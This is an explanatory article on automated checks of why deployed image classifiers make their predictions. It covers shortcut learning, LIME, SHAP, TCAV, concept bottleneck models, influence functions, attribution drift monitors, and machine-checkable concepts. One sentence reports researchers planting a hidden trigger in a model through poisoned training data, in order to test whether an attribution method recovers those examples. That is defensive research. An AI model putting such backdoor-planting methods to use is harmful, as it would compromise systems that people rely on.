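# Automated concept-based explanation checks on deployed model predictions

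## What is an explanation check on a model's prediction?

An explanation check tests whether a machine-learning model made a prediction for a reason that a knowledgeable person would accept. It adds to ordinary testing, which only measures whether the model's answers are right. In an ordinary test, a person labels a set of photographs, the model labels the same set, and the tester counts how often the two agree. A model can give right answers for a bad reason, and it will start giving wrong ones when that reason no longer matches the truth.

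The standard example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?*, in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built a bad classifier on purpose. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, in this case "wolf" and "husky". They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. Snow was a shortcut, which is a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not a sound reason for it.

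Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning then saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky, and a husky with snow for a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the same photographs with the most influential patches marked, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Most students had distrusted the classifier even before they saw the marked patches, which is unsurprising because both mistakes suggested that it was relying on snow.

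Widely used models have the same fault. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) studied CLIP, a vision-language model, which places images and text in a single space so that software can measure how well a picture matches a phrase. CLIP correctly named a bird, the water ouzel, because of the water around it. When the researchers used image-editing software to set objects from 33 classes against 20 backgrounds, accuracy fell by about 24 percentage points on average, by more than 50 for some classes and hardly at all for others. But on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they traced only 9.1% of CLIP's errors to the background. Far more came from confusing lookalikes such as chimpanzees and siamangs. Counting errors is therefore a poor way to find predictions made for bad reasons, and it misses correct predictions like the water ouzel entirely.

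Larger models that answer questions about images still have the problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, a 2025 benchmark, tested 15 such models on 124 real shortcuts and found that even the leading ones frequently relied on them. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models that report objects that aren't in the picture because those objects usually appear with that background.

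### Three steps, two of them human

The students' second look at the photographs was an explanation check in three steps. First, software found what had driven each prediction. The students then put that into terms they understood by recognising the marked patches as snow. Finally, they judged whether snow is a good reason to call an animal a wolf. An explanation check that judges whether a single prediction fits the explanation found for it is called an explanation-conformity check, and it flags predictions that do not fit.

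The software was LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It cuts a photograph into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible. Each patch's weight is its relevance score, a number for how much that patch contributed to the prediction.

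Even this step can go wrong. Sokol and Flach (2020) point out in *LIMEtree* that LIME hides a patch by filling it with its own average colour, which hides very little if the patch was already nearly uniform, as a patch of snow is. In their test, an image network gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 83% for one photograph, and still gave it 77% after they had covered all but one patch in this way. When they used black instead, "Eskimo dog" dropped out of the network's top two guesses. The wolf result does not depend on this step, because the 60 extra photographs showed the snow rule independently of LIME.

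People did the other two steps, and most methods at the time relied on people at some stage. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first fully automated check and sorted earlier methods by what people must label by hand. Some methods need labeled inputs, LIME needs labeled intermediate components, and saliency maps, which mark the influential pixels of a picture, need both.

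People can do that work for ten photographs, but not for everything a deployed classifier labels. In another of their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to read explanations of a text classifier's predictions and mark the words that looked like bad reasons. A batch of ten took 3.6 minutes on average, or about 22 seconds each. *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports that SpeciesNet, Google's classifier for pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras, can label 250,000 or more images a day on a cheap gaming graphics card. At 22 seconds each, checking one day's output would take about 1,500 hours, or a working day for nearly 190 people. This estimate is rough because judging words is different from judging photographs, but checking every prediction by hand would be impractical even if the estimate were several times too high. Volunteers working on photographs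 from the Serengeti had already fallen behind when they only had to name the animals.

Content moderation operates at an even larger scale. Online platforms in the European Union must file a statement of reasons for each moderation decision, and the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* shows about 3.8 billion statements over 180 days. It lists 43% of the decisions as fully automated, or about nine million a day.

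### From activations to concepts

To do the second step without people, software must link the numbers inside a model to properties that people have words for. Nearly all modern image classifiers are neural networks, which pass an input through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and these intermediate numbers are called the network's activations for that input. The last layer produces one number per class, called the class score or logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. A photograph that scores 4.1 for "wolf" and 2.7 for "husky" is classified as a wolf.

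A concept is a property that people can recognise and name, such as stripes, wheels or snow, whereas a single activation seldom means anything to a person. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) represents a concept as a function that gives every input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). A concept detector is a classifier that estimates this number from either the input or the activations. The mathematical definition doesn't guarantee that people can name the property, so the name has to come from labelled examples or from someone who studies what the detector responds to.

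### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to attach concepts to a trained network without changing it. An analyst interested in stripes collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. Each photograph becomes a point in a space with one dimension per activation. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the striped points from the random ones. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to that boundary and points to the striped side. For some concepts, 30 photographs were enough.

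With the vector in hand, the analyst can ask what stripes do to the score for "zebra". Take one zebra photograph, move its activations a tiny step along the vector, and see whether the zebra score goes up. Write h(x) for the activations of input x, g for the function that turns activations into the zebra score, and v for the vector, scaled to length one. The sensitivity is then

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v

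which is the slope of the class score in the direction of the concept. The TCAV score (for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) is the share of the class's inputs for which that slope is positive:

TCAV score = (number of inputs in the class with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of inputs in the class)

If the step towards stripes raises the zebra score in 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. TCAV uses only the sign of the slope, so a tiny rise counts as much as a steep one.

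Even a meaningless collection of photographs yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, against different random photographs, and keep the concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. For zebras, they used this test to reject dots, despite a high score, and keep stripes.

They also tried TCAV on a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. For the mild grade, one kind of aneurysm had a fairly high TCAV score, although doctors associate it with a more severe grade. The model did often grade mild cases too high, and the doctor they consulted wanted it to give that sign less weight. TCAV provided a reason in medical terms, but people first had to choose the concepts and gather the examples, and a doctor had to recognize that the reason was a bad one.

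### Concept bottleneck models

The other approach builds the concepts into the model from the start. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a value for every concept on a fixed list, then predicts the label from those values alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this design from earlier work. Its models graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, and identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

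Predicting concepts first had little effect on accuracy. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models did slightly better than an ordinary network. On the birds, the best one got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Bottleneck models also let a user change a concept value and see how the prediction changes. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct that value and get a new grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on the x-rays, supplying the true values of just two concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a grading scale from 0 to 3.

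All this assumes that the number in the "bone spur" slot tracks bone spurs. Developers can train the two parts independently, in sequence, or jointly. Joint training minimises the label error plus λ times the concept error, so a small λ gives the concepts little weight. With λ at 0.01 on the x-rays, the values in the bottleneck matched the named concepts so poorly that replacing them with the true concept values made the grades slightly worse.

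Training also requires concept labels, which *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) identifies as the obstacle to using such models at scale. Some newer designs use a language model to produce the labels. Others learn concepts without labels, so users must work out what each concept represents.

### Present, encoded, relied on

Someone who reports that "the model used snow" might mean one of three things. The weakest claim is that the concept is present in the input, meaning that the photograph contains snow. A stronger claim is that the model's activations encode snow, so that a detector could tell snowy photographs from others using the activations alone. The strongest claim is that the prediction relied on snow, so that it would have been different if the snow were removed and everything else stayed the same.

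You can see whether a concept is present in a photograph by looking at it, but whether a model's activations encode that concept is a statistical question about many inputs. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a paper on testing drone-recognition benchmarks, says that activations encode a concept if the mutual information between the two, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, exceeds some threshold above zero. This definition does not depend on any particular detector. A linear detector may fail to read a concept that a more flexible one would recover, so a failed detector does not prove that the concept is missing from the activations.

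A network can encode information that plays no part in its output, so finding a concept in the activations does not show that the prediction relies on it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make this one of their principles for research on the inner workings of networks. They advise removing or altering the information and checking whether the later computation changes as expected. Koh and colleagues had conceded that, with detectors fitted to a finished network, it is hard to test whether a narrow joint space found in the activations affects the grade. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) separates encoding from reliance in image networks, using one direction in the activations to detect where a concept is and another to measure how the prediction responds when the concept varies.

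Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a mismatch between the information a network encoded and the information it used to make predictions. They trained the network to count black shapes, then copied the activations at a shape's position from one image into the run for another image with a different count. In the final layers, a linear detector could read the total count from those activations with more than 90% accuracy, yet swapping them did not change the predicted count. In the middle layers, the detector was much less accurate, but the swap changed the prediction, for example from one to two. The experiment used a single small network and artificial images, so it shows that this mismatch can occur, but not how common it is.

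Whether a concept is present in the input can also differ from whether the model encodes it. Sinha and Zhang describe an experiment in which researchers masked the part of a picture that contained a concept, and bottleneck models still gave values for that concept.

The TCAV slope is somewhere between a measure of encoding and a measure of reliance. Unlike a detector, it measures how the class score responds, but only to a tiny step in the activations. It takes separate tests to find out whether the label would stay the same if the zebra's stripes were removed.

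### One prediction or the whole model

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave sensibly once deployed. An explanation-conformity check addresses the first kind of trust, and a model audit, which examines the model as a whole, addresses the second. The TCAV score is an audit tool because it describes a group of inputs. A score of 0.9 for stripes means that the slope S(x) is positive for 90% of the zebra photographs tested, but it may not be positive for a particular new photograph. S(x) can be computed for each photograph, but the score records only the share that are positive.

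Accuracy figures have the same limit. Birch and Morris report that when SpeciesNet names a species, it is right 94.5% of the time on test projects held out from its training. A ranger with one picture that SpeciesNet has labeled a puma cannot tell from that figure whether the label is wrong.

A bad result on one prediction doesn't show that the model is bad, since an unusual photograph can mislead a good classifier. An audit of the model can use a sample of predictions, take weeks and involve experts. LIME, for example, includes a procedure for choosing a small, varied set of predictions for a person to inspect. A check on a deployed model has to cover every prediction and finish before anyone acts on that prediction.

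## How does checking concepts differ from feature importance and training-data influence?

Methods for explaining a single prediction fall into three families. Feature importance scores the parts of the input, training-data influence ranks the examples the model learned from, and concept methods score properties people can name. They differ in how easily software can compare their results with a written rule.

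Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a "wolf" score of 3. Snow contributes 2, spread over 100 background pixels at 0.02 each, and the muzzle contributes the other 1. The classifier's owner has a written rule that snow may contribute at most a tenth of a wolf score. This prediction breaks the rule, so an automated check should flag it.

### Feature importance

Feature importance gives each part of the input a relevance score for how much it raised or lowered the model's score. Here, each background pixel gets 0.02, and if the muzzle covers ten pixels, each of those gets 0.1. A picture coloured by these scores would show a bright muzzle on a faint background, although the background contributed twice as much in total.

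The running time of LIME, the method from the wolf and husky experiment, grows with the number of altered copies it makes. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a set of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but a prediction by Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes. Computers are faster now, but the model must still run once for each copy. For the 250,000 images that SpeciesNet can label in a day, that would be 1.25 billion runs. LIME also cannot identify a reason that has no location in the picture, such as the sepia tone that leads a model to label a photograph "retro".

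SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, takes its relevance scores from game theory. Imagine revealing the features of an input to the model one at a time, in some order, and noting how much the output changes when feature j appears. The Shapley value of j is the average of that change over all possible orders:

φ(j) = average over all orders of [f(features before j, and j) − f(features before j)]

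In the toy case, a background pixel adds 0.02 whenever it appears, so its Shapley value is 0.02. The averaging matters when features interact, for example if snow affects the prediction only when the animal's fur is pale. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of additive scores has certain desirable properties, including that the scores add up to the model's output.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation. The 100 background pixels alone have more than 10³⁰ subsets, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing the values exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of features grows. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, therefore approximates them with a weighted sum like LIME's.

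Gradient saliency takes much less computation. It computes the slope of the class score with respect to every pixel, which takes one forward and one backward run of the network. SmoothGrad repeats this on many noisy copies of the picture, often 50, and averages the slopes. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along the way from a baseline picture, usually all black, to the real photograph, then multiplies each pixel's average slope by its distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero because its distance is zero, even if it belongs to the wolf's nose. Guided Backpropagation changes the backward run so that only positive signals get through.

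A saliency map can look convincing yet have little to do with what the network learned. Researchers check for this with a randomisation test, in which they replace some of the trained weights with random numbers and compute the map again. The network can no longer tell a wolf from a husky, so a map that reflected its training should change. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) summarises several studies of methods that filter the backward pass as Guided Backpropagation does. The maps from these methods generally stayed the same whatever the weights in the network's higher layers were.

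Software can check relevance scores against a rule if each feature has a fixed meaning, as words do. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated such a check on product reviews. They declared a random quarter of the words untrustworthy and counted a prediction as faulty if it changed when they deleted those words from the review. They then tried to identify the faulty predictions from the explanation alone, by removing the same words from LIME's weighted sum and checking whether the label changed. LIME identified faulty predictions better than three other explanation methods on every classifier they tried.

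The same pixel position may show snow in one photograph and fur in the next, so a rule about snow cannot refer to it. Software can still look for patterns in where the importance scores fall. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and uses statistical tests to compare different models' rankings over a whole dataset. This can locate a shortcut that always appears in the same part of the image, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an x-ray, without anyone naming it. However, the method is designed for model audits rather than explanation-conformity checks.

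### Training-data influence

Training-data influence tells the owner which training examples a prediction depends on. The direct way to find out is to delete one photograph, retrain the model, see how the prediction changes, and repeat this for every other photograph. Koh and Liang avoided the retraining in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) by adapting a tool from statistics. The influence function estimates how the model's loss on a test photograph x, a number for how wrong its output is, would respond if a training photograph z counted slightly more:

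I(x, z) = −∇ℓ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, the direction in parameter space that raises this loss fastest, and ∇ℓ(x) is the same for the test photograph. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, is used to estimate how far z would move the parameters, given that all the other training photographs affect them too. A negative I means that more weight on z would lower the loss on x. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that, with n training examples, removing z changes the result by about −I/n.

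When a deployed model makes a prediction, nobody knows the correct label yet. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) therefore measures the loss against the model's predicted label. It also reverses the sign of the influence score, so a positive score for a training example means the model would be less confident without it.

For the toy wolf, the output is a ranked list of training photographs, probably with wolves in snow at the top. Those photographs also show muzzles, so nobody can tell from the list whether the snow or the muzzle made them influential. A person could look through the top ten and notice the snow. Software could check how many of the top ten show the predicted animal, but all ten would be wolves, so the prediction would pass.

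An automatic check works better when the training examples are faulty. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) scores sets of training examples by how much information about a prediction the model would lose without them. In controlled attacks, the researchers planted a hidden trigger in the model by adding poisoned examples to its training data, and the method retrieved those examples. If the owner has a list of suspect examples, software can check whether the most influential examples are on it.

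Using the formula directly takes a lot of computation. A network with 25 million parameters has a Hessian with 625 trillion entries, so in practice everyone approximates it. Adebayo and colleagues trained a simple linear model to imitate each of their networks and computed influence on that model, whose outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's. Even with an approximation, ranking the training set requires computing a score for every example in it.

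*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) presents a newer method that estimates the same quantity but does most of the computation before deployment. It prepares two versions of the model's parameters, one as if a training example had counted a little more and one as if it had counted a little less. For each new prediction, it runs the model forward with both versions and compares the outputs, with no backward pass. This makes influence much more practical to estimate for a deployed model, but the result is still a score for training examples rather than a reason in words.

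The estimates can also be wrong. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting training data.

### A concept score and a written rule

For the same photograph, a concept method attributes two thirds of the prediction to snow and one third to the muzzle. The rule allows snow at most one tenth, so software can compare the two numbers and flag the photograph. It can then do the same for the next 250,000. Once the concept detectors are trained, each check takes little more than one run of the classifier and some arithmetic.

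Most of the work comes before the check, in preparing the concepts and writing the rule. If the owner never thought of snow, the software can't check for it. Even when snow contributes two thirds of the wolf score, the label may not depend on it. Removing the snow would lower the wolf score from 3 to 1. The label would stay "wolf" if the photograph's "husky" score is 0.5, but would change to "husky" if that score is 1.5.

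### Alarms for drifting feature importance

A big advantage of feature importance over concept checks is that companies already run it unattended on deployed models. *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes an incident at Google in October 2019. An engineer received an alert that one input feature had suddenly lost importance in a model that recommended content to billions of users. Accuracy had also dropped sharply. A change to Google's infrastructure had left the feature missing for many inputs. After the engineer retrained the model, two other features took over and accuracy recovered.

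Monitoring feature importance involves computing relevance scores for recent predictions, averaging them for each feature, and comparing the averages with those from the training data or an earlier period. This doesn't require the right answers, which is useful because they often arrive late. A lender, for example, may wait months to learn whether a borrower repays.

Amazon's version compares rankings. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, gives the example of a college admissions model:

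| Feature | Average score in training data | Average score in live data |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Grade average | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The monitor sorts the features by their live scores but gives each feature its training score, a(f). It divides each by a number that grows with the feature's position i in the ranking, adds up the results, and divides the total by what the original ranking would have given:

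NDCG = [Σ a(live feature i) ÷ log₂(i + 1)] ÷ [Σ a(training feature i) ÷ log₂(i + 1)]

Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) is 1 when the ranking is unchanged. In the admissions example, the sum is 0.05 + 0.32 + 0.35 = 0.72 for the live ranking and 0.70 + 0.32 + 0.03 = 1.04 (added before rounding) for the original. Dividing the first by the second gives an NDCG of 0.69, and the service raises an alert for any value below 0.90. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, report that the service analyses predictions in hourly batches and that recording the inputs and outputs adds less than 1% to processor and memory load.

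The same formula shows that a drift alert is not a warning about bad reasons. Suppose the owner of the wolf classifier could monitor snow and muzzle as two features, with average scores of 2 and 1 in the training data. If the classifier keeps using snow twice as much as the muzzle, the NDCG stays at 1 and the owner gets no alert, even though every prediction breaks the owner's rule. In summer the snow melts and the muzzle becomes the more important feature. The NDCG then falls to (1 + 1.26) ÷ (2 + 0.63) = 0.86, and the owner gets an alert even though the classifier now relies mainly on the right feature.

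Taly and Sato give an example in which the monitor misses a complete failure. The right answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, but the model copies the first input. The model is always right on the training data, where the second input is always 0, and always wrong after deployment, where the second input is always 1. Its relevance scores don't change, because it never used the second input.

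Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* also lists harmless reasons the importance of a feature can shift: the season, a different mix of users, or a change in how a data source records its values. By default, the service checks once a day and sends an alert when the distance from the baseline exceeds 0.3 for any feature, and a person then has to find out what happened.

These services work mainly on tables, where every column already has a name, such as "grade average". Google advises customers to add up the scores of related columns, such as all those about a loan's type, and monitor the total. This is the same step as adding up 100 background pixels and calling the sum "snow", except that in a table the columns to add are the same for every input. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* tracks attribution drift only for tabular data, in a preview that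 Microsoft doesn't recommend for production use. Amazon's customers had to supply their own analysis software to monitor image models, and Nigenda and colleagues report that only one in three customers did so.

Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* lists SHAP-based monitoring in the second version of its service, which is still in preview. Amazon closed SageMaker Clarify, the product that computes its relevance scores, to new customers on July 30, 2026. AWS's *Clarify availability change* directs new customers to the free SHAP library, which Clarify uses, and to sample code that runs the library on a schedule.

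### Where the families overlap

Mathematically, relevance scores can apply to concepts as well as pixels. The TCAV slope is a gradient like the one in a saliency map, but taken along a concept's direction in the activations. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) groups Integrated Gradients with Concept Relevance Propagation, which computes relevance scores for concepts inside the network.

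The influence formula is just as flexible, because it works with any quantity that depends on the model's parameters. To find the training photographs that led the network to respond to snow, an analyst could replace the loss on a test photograph with the output of a snow detector that reads the activations. *Concept Influence* (2026) takes a similar approach, using tools for interpreting a model's internals to make training-data attribution faster and more accurate.

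*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) combines feature importance with training-data influence. Its method links a prediction to specific regions of specific training images, so for the toy wolf it could mark the snow in the most influential photographs. In the paper's experiments, the method revealed shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary attribution methods missed. A person still has to look at the marked region and recognise it as snow.

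### Tests on models with planted shortcuts

Adebayo and colleagues compared all three kinds of explanation in 2022. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand x-rays, grade arthritis from knee x-rays, and identify dog breeds. In each case they added one of three shortcuts to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, stripes, or a blurred background.

They then checked that the networks relied on the shortcut by adding it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counting how often the prediction switched to the class with the shortcut. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

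For the saliency methods, the researchers compared each map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marked only the tag. They used a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical and two unrelated photographs score below 0.005. The normal networks should have scored low, because they ignored the tag:

| Method | Bone age, network relies on tag | Bone age, normal network | Dog breeds, network relies on tag | Dog breeds, normal network |
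|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag nearly as strongly when the network did not rely on it as when it did. For dog breeds, the plain gradient even matched the ideal map better on the normal network. Guided Backpropagation came closest to the ideal map on the networks that relied on the tag, but it also gave the most false alarms. This fits the randomisation tests, because a map that hardly depends on the higher layers will mark a conspicuous tag whether or not the network uses it.

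TCAV gave fewer false alarms. When the researchers tested for each shortcut explicitly, it detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the ulna, the scores did not differ detectably between a network that relied on a shortcut and a normal one. Influence functions ranked more tagged training images near the top when the network relied on the tag and the test image also had one. An analyst who didn't suspect the tag would have no reason to choose a tagged test image.

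Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among people who had not been told about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a classifier that relied on one was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without, so no group clearly rejected it. Among people who had been warned, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2, compared with 3 for SmoothGrad or influence functions. Named concepts therefore helped people who already knew what to look for, as someone who has written a rule about snow does.

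*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) argues that these measures are hard to interpret and can't be compared between families. In one test, a perfect heatmap scored 1.000 on Adebayo and colleagues' measure for known shortcuts, and a pure-noise heatmap scored 0.965.

Their alternative replaced the human judge with a second classifier, which predicted from the explanations alone whether they came from a model with a shortcut. For each shortcut, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, then used 70 of each to train the classifier and the other 30 of each to test it. Guessing would be right half the time. The images were simple drawn shapes, and the shortcuts were a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole picture.

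| Explanation | Flat shapes (dSprites) | Three-dimensional scenes (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (Integrated Gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

Concepts did worst in five of the six comparisons. Cardozo and colleagues point out that a concept explanation contains far fewer numbers than a heatmap, so the judge gets less data. The judge could even recognise the bad models from heatmaps of images that did not contain the shortcut and belonged to unaffected classes, where a person would see nothing unusual. Pixel scores may therefore hold more information about shortcuts than concept scores, although people can't read it. But the judge had learned from 70 models with the exact shortcut it had to detect. The owner of a single deployed classifier has no such collection, and the judge's verdict would not identify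 the shortcut.

Despite later work, people still need to know what to look for. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, found that standard explanation tools still struggle to reveal shortcuts, especially complex ones, without extra analysis, and that deciding which features are shortcuts requires knowledge of the subject.

Concept methods also differ greatly from one another. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained models on data in which a planted shortcut revealed the answer for 0% to 100% of the images, in steps of 10 percentage points. It tested whether the scores for real concepts changed as the models came to depend on the shortcut instead. The scores from its own method tracked this change closely, with correlations of 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. None of three versions of an older method, which fits a concept bottleneck to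 a finished model, did so reliably on both. This suggests that scores for known concepts can reveal a shortcut nobody has named, which TCAV's scores failed to do in 2022. However, the evidence comes from comparing 11 models, and the owner of one deployed model would need a comparable model without the shortcut to know what the scores should have been.

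## How can concepts be defined and checked with no human input?

The concept methods described so far require people to prepare the concepts and write the rule before any check can run. Nanda and colleagues built the first fully automated check by deriving both the concepts and the rule from the class labels, which a classifier's training set already contains. They call these concepts "machine-checkable."

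### One concept for each pair of classes

People often explain a classifier's output by pointing to a property that some classes share and others lack. If a classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs and zebras, for example, the property could be paws, which cats and dogs have and zebras don't. Nanda and colleagues assume that such a property exists, without asking anyone to find it, and define the concept "cat/dog" as whatever cats and dogs have in common and zebras lack.

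In principle, every group of classes could have its own concept. That makes 2^K − 1 concepts for K classes, which is seven for the three animals but about 10³⁰ for 100 classes. The main experiments therefore used only pairs. K classes form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and each class belongs to K − 1 of them. Ten classes give 45 concepts, nine for each class, and 100 classes give 4,950 concepts, 99 for each class. (Nanda and colleagues print 4,095, which must be a slip.)

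The class of a photograph then determines which concepts it should contain:

| Class | cat/dog | cat/zebra | dog/zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Zebra | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rows provide the labels for training concept detectors, so every cat photograph is an example of cat/dog and cat/zebra and a counterexample of dog/zebra. The check later uses the same rows, so if the classifier predicts "cat", the detectors should return 1, 1, 0.

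Nobody can name these concepts, so they are not concepts in the usual sense. Nanda and colleagues suggest that cat/dog could stand for a paw, the absence of stripes, or some combination of such features. Other pairs, such as the paper's example of dog/airplane, may have nothing in common. The researchers expected detectors to do badly on meaningless pairs, such as cat/kite, which would let software drop those concepts during training.

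The results suggest this wouldn't work. On a dataset with ten classes, 91% of predictions matched the detectors on all 45 concepts, including the dog/airplane concept. A network that can recognise dogs and airplanes can learn to respond to either, even if they share no visible property.

### A second output layer

To detect the concepts, Nanda and colleagues add a second output layer to a trained classifier, next to the one that produces the class scores. The new layer takes the same activations as input and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each concept. A number above 0.5 means the concept is present. Training adjusts only the new layer, so the classifier's predictions stay the same.

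Developers can also train the whole network with both output layers at once, minimising λ times the class error plus (1 − λ) times the concept error, where λ sets the weight of each. The two approaches gave similar results, and the published figures come from adding the layer afterwards.

For each new prediction, software compares the detected concepts with the row for the predicted class:

agreement = (number of concepts that match the row) ÷ (number of concepts)

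The prediction passes if the agreement reaches a threshold t. Suppose the classifier predicts "cat" and the detectors return (1, 0, 0). The row for "cat" is (1, 1, 0), so two of the three values match and the agreement is 2/3. The check flags the prediction if t is 1.

The row for "dog" is (1, 0, 1), which also matches in two places, and the row for "zebra" matches in none. The detector outputs therefore rule out the zebra but don't distinguish between the cat and the dog. With a threshold of 0.6, the prediction would have passed, and so would a prediction of "dog".

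A higher threshold makes the check stricter, so fewer predictions pass. Nanda and colleagues state the opposite in their main text but describe it correctly in their appendix.

The main advantage of this design for a deployed model is that it takes little computation. LIME needs thousands of runs of the classifier to explain one photograph, while this check needs one run and one extra layer. The layer gets large when there are many classes, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need 499,500 concepts. Nanda and colleagues suggest using a random subset when there are too many pairs, but their experiments use at most 100 classes.

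Someone still has to label the training photographs by class and choose the threshold. For the experiments, the researchers picked thresholds that let a reasonably large number of predictions pass.

### Accuracy of passed and flagged predictions

Nanda and colleagues tested the check on three standard small-image datasets, each with 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, CIFAR-100 has 100 varied classes, and Fashion-MNIST has ten classes of clothing, shoes and bags. The threshold was 0.98 for CIFAR-100 and 1 for the two ten-class datasets, where a single mismatch among the 45 concepts was enough to flag a prediction.

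| Dataset | Accuracy on all predictions | Coverage (share that passed) | Accuracy of passed predictions | Accuracy of flagged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89% | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92% | 70% | 99% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59% | 84% | 65% | 30% |

Passed predictions were more accurate than flagged ones on every dataset, by 22 to 45 percentage points. The agreement score therefore helps predict whether an answer is right.

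Defining concepts by groups of three classes on CIFAR-10 gave 120 concepts instead of 45. Coverage fell from 91% to 89%, and the accuracy of passed predictions rose from 93% to 94%. Using more concepts had much the same effect as making the threshold slightly stricter.

They then tested whether people also find the flagged pictures hard. Online workers saw 344 CIFAR-10 pictures for one second each and chose one of the ten classes. The researchers collected an average of about 30 answers per picture and weighted the results to match the whole test set. Workers were right 91% of the time on pictures that had passed and 83% of the time on flagged ones. They also disagreed more about the flagged pictures.

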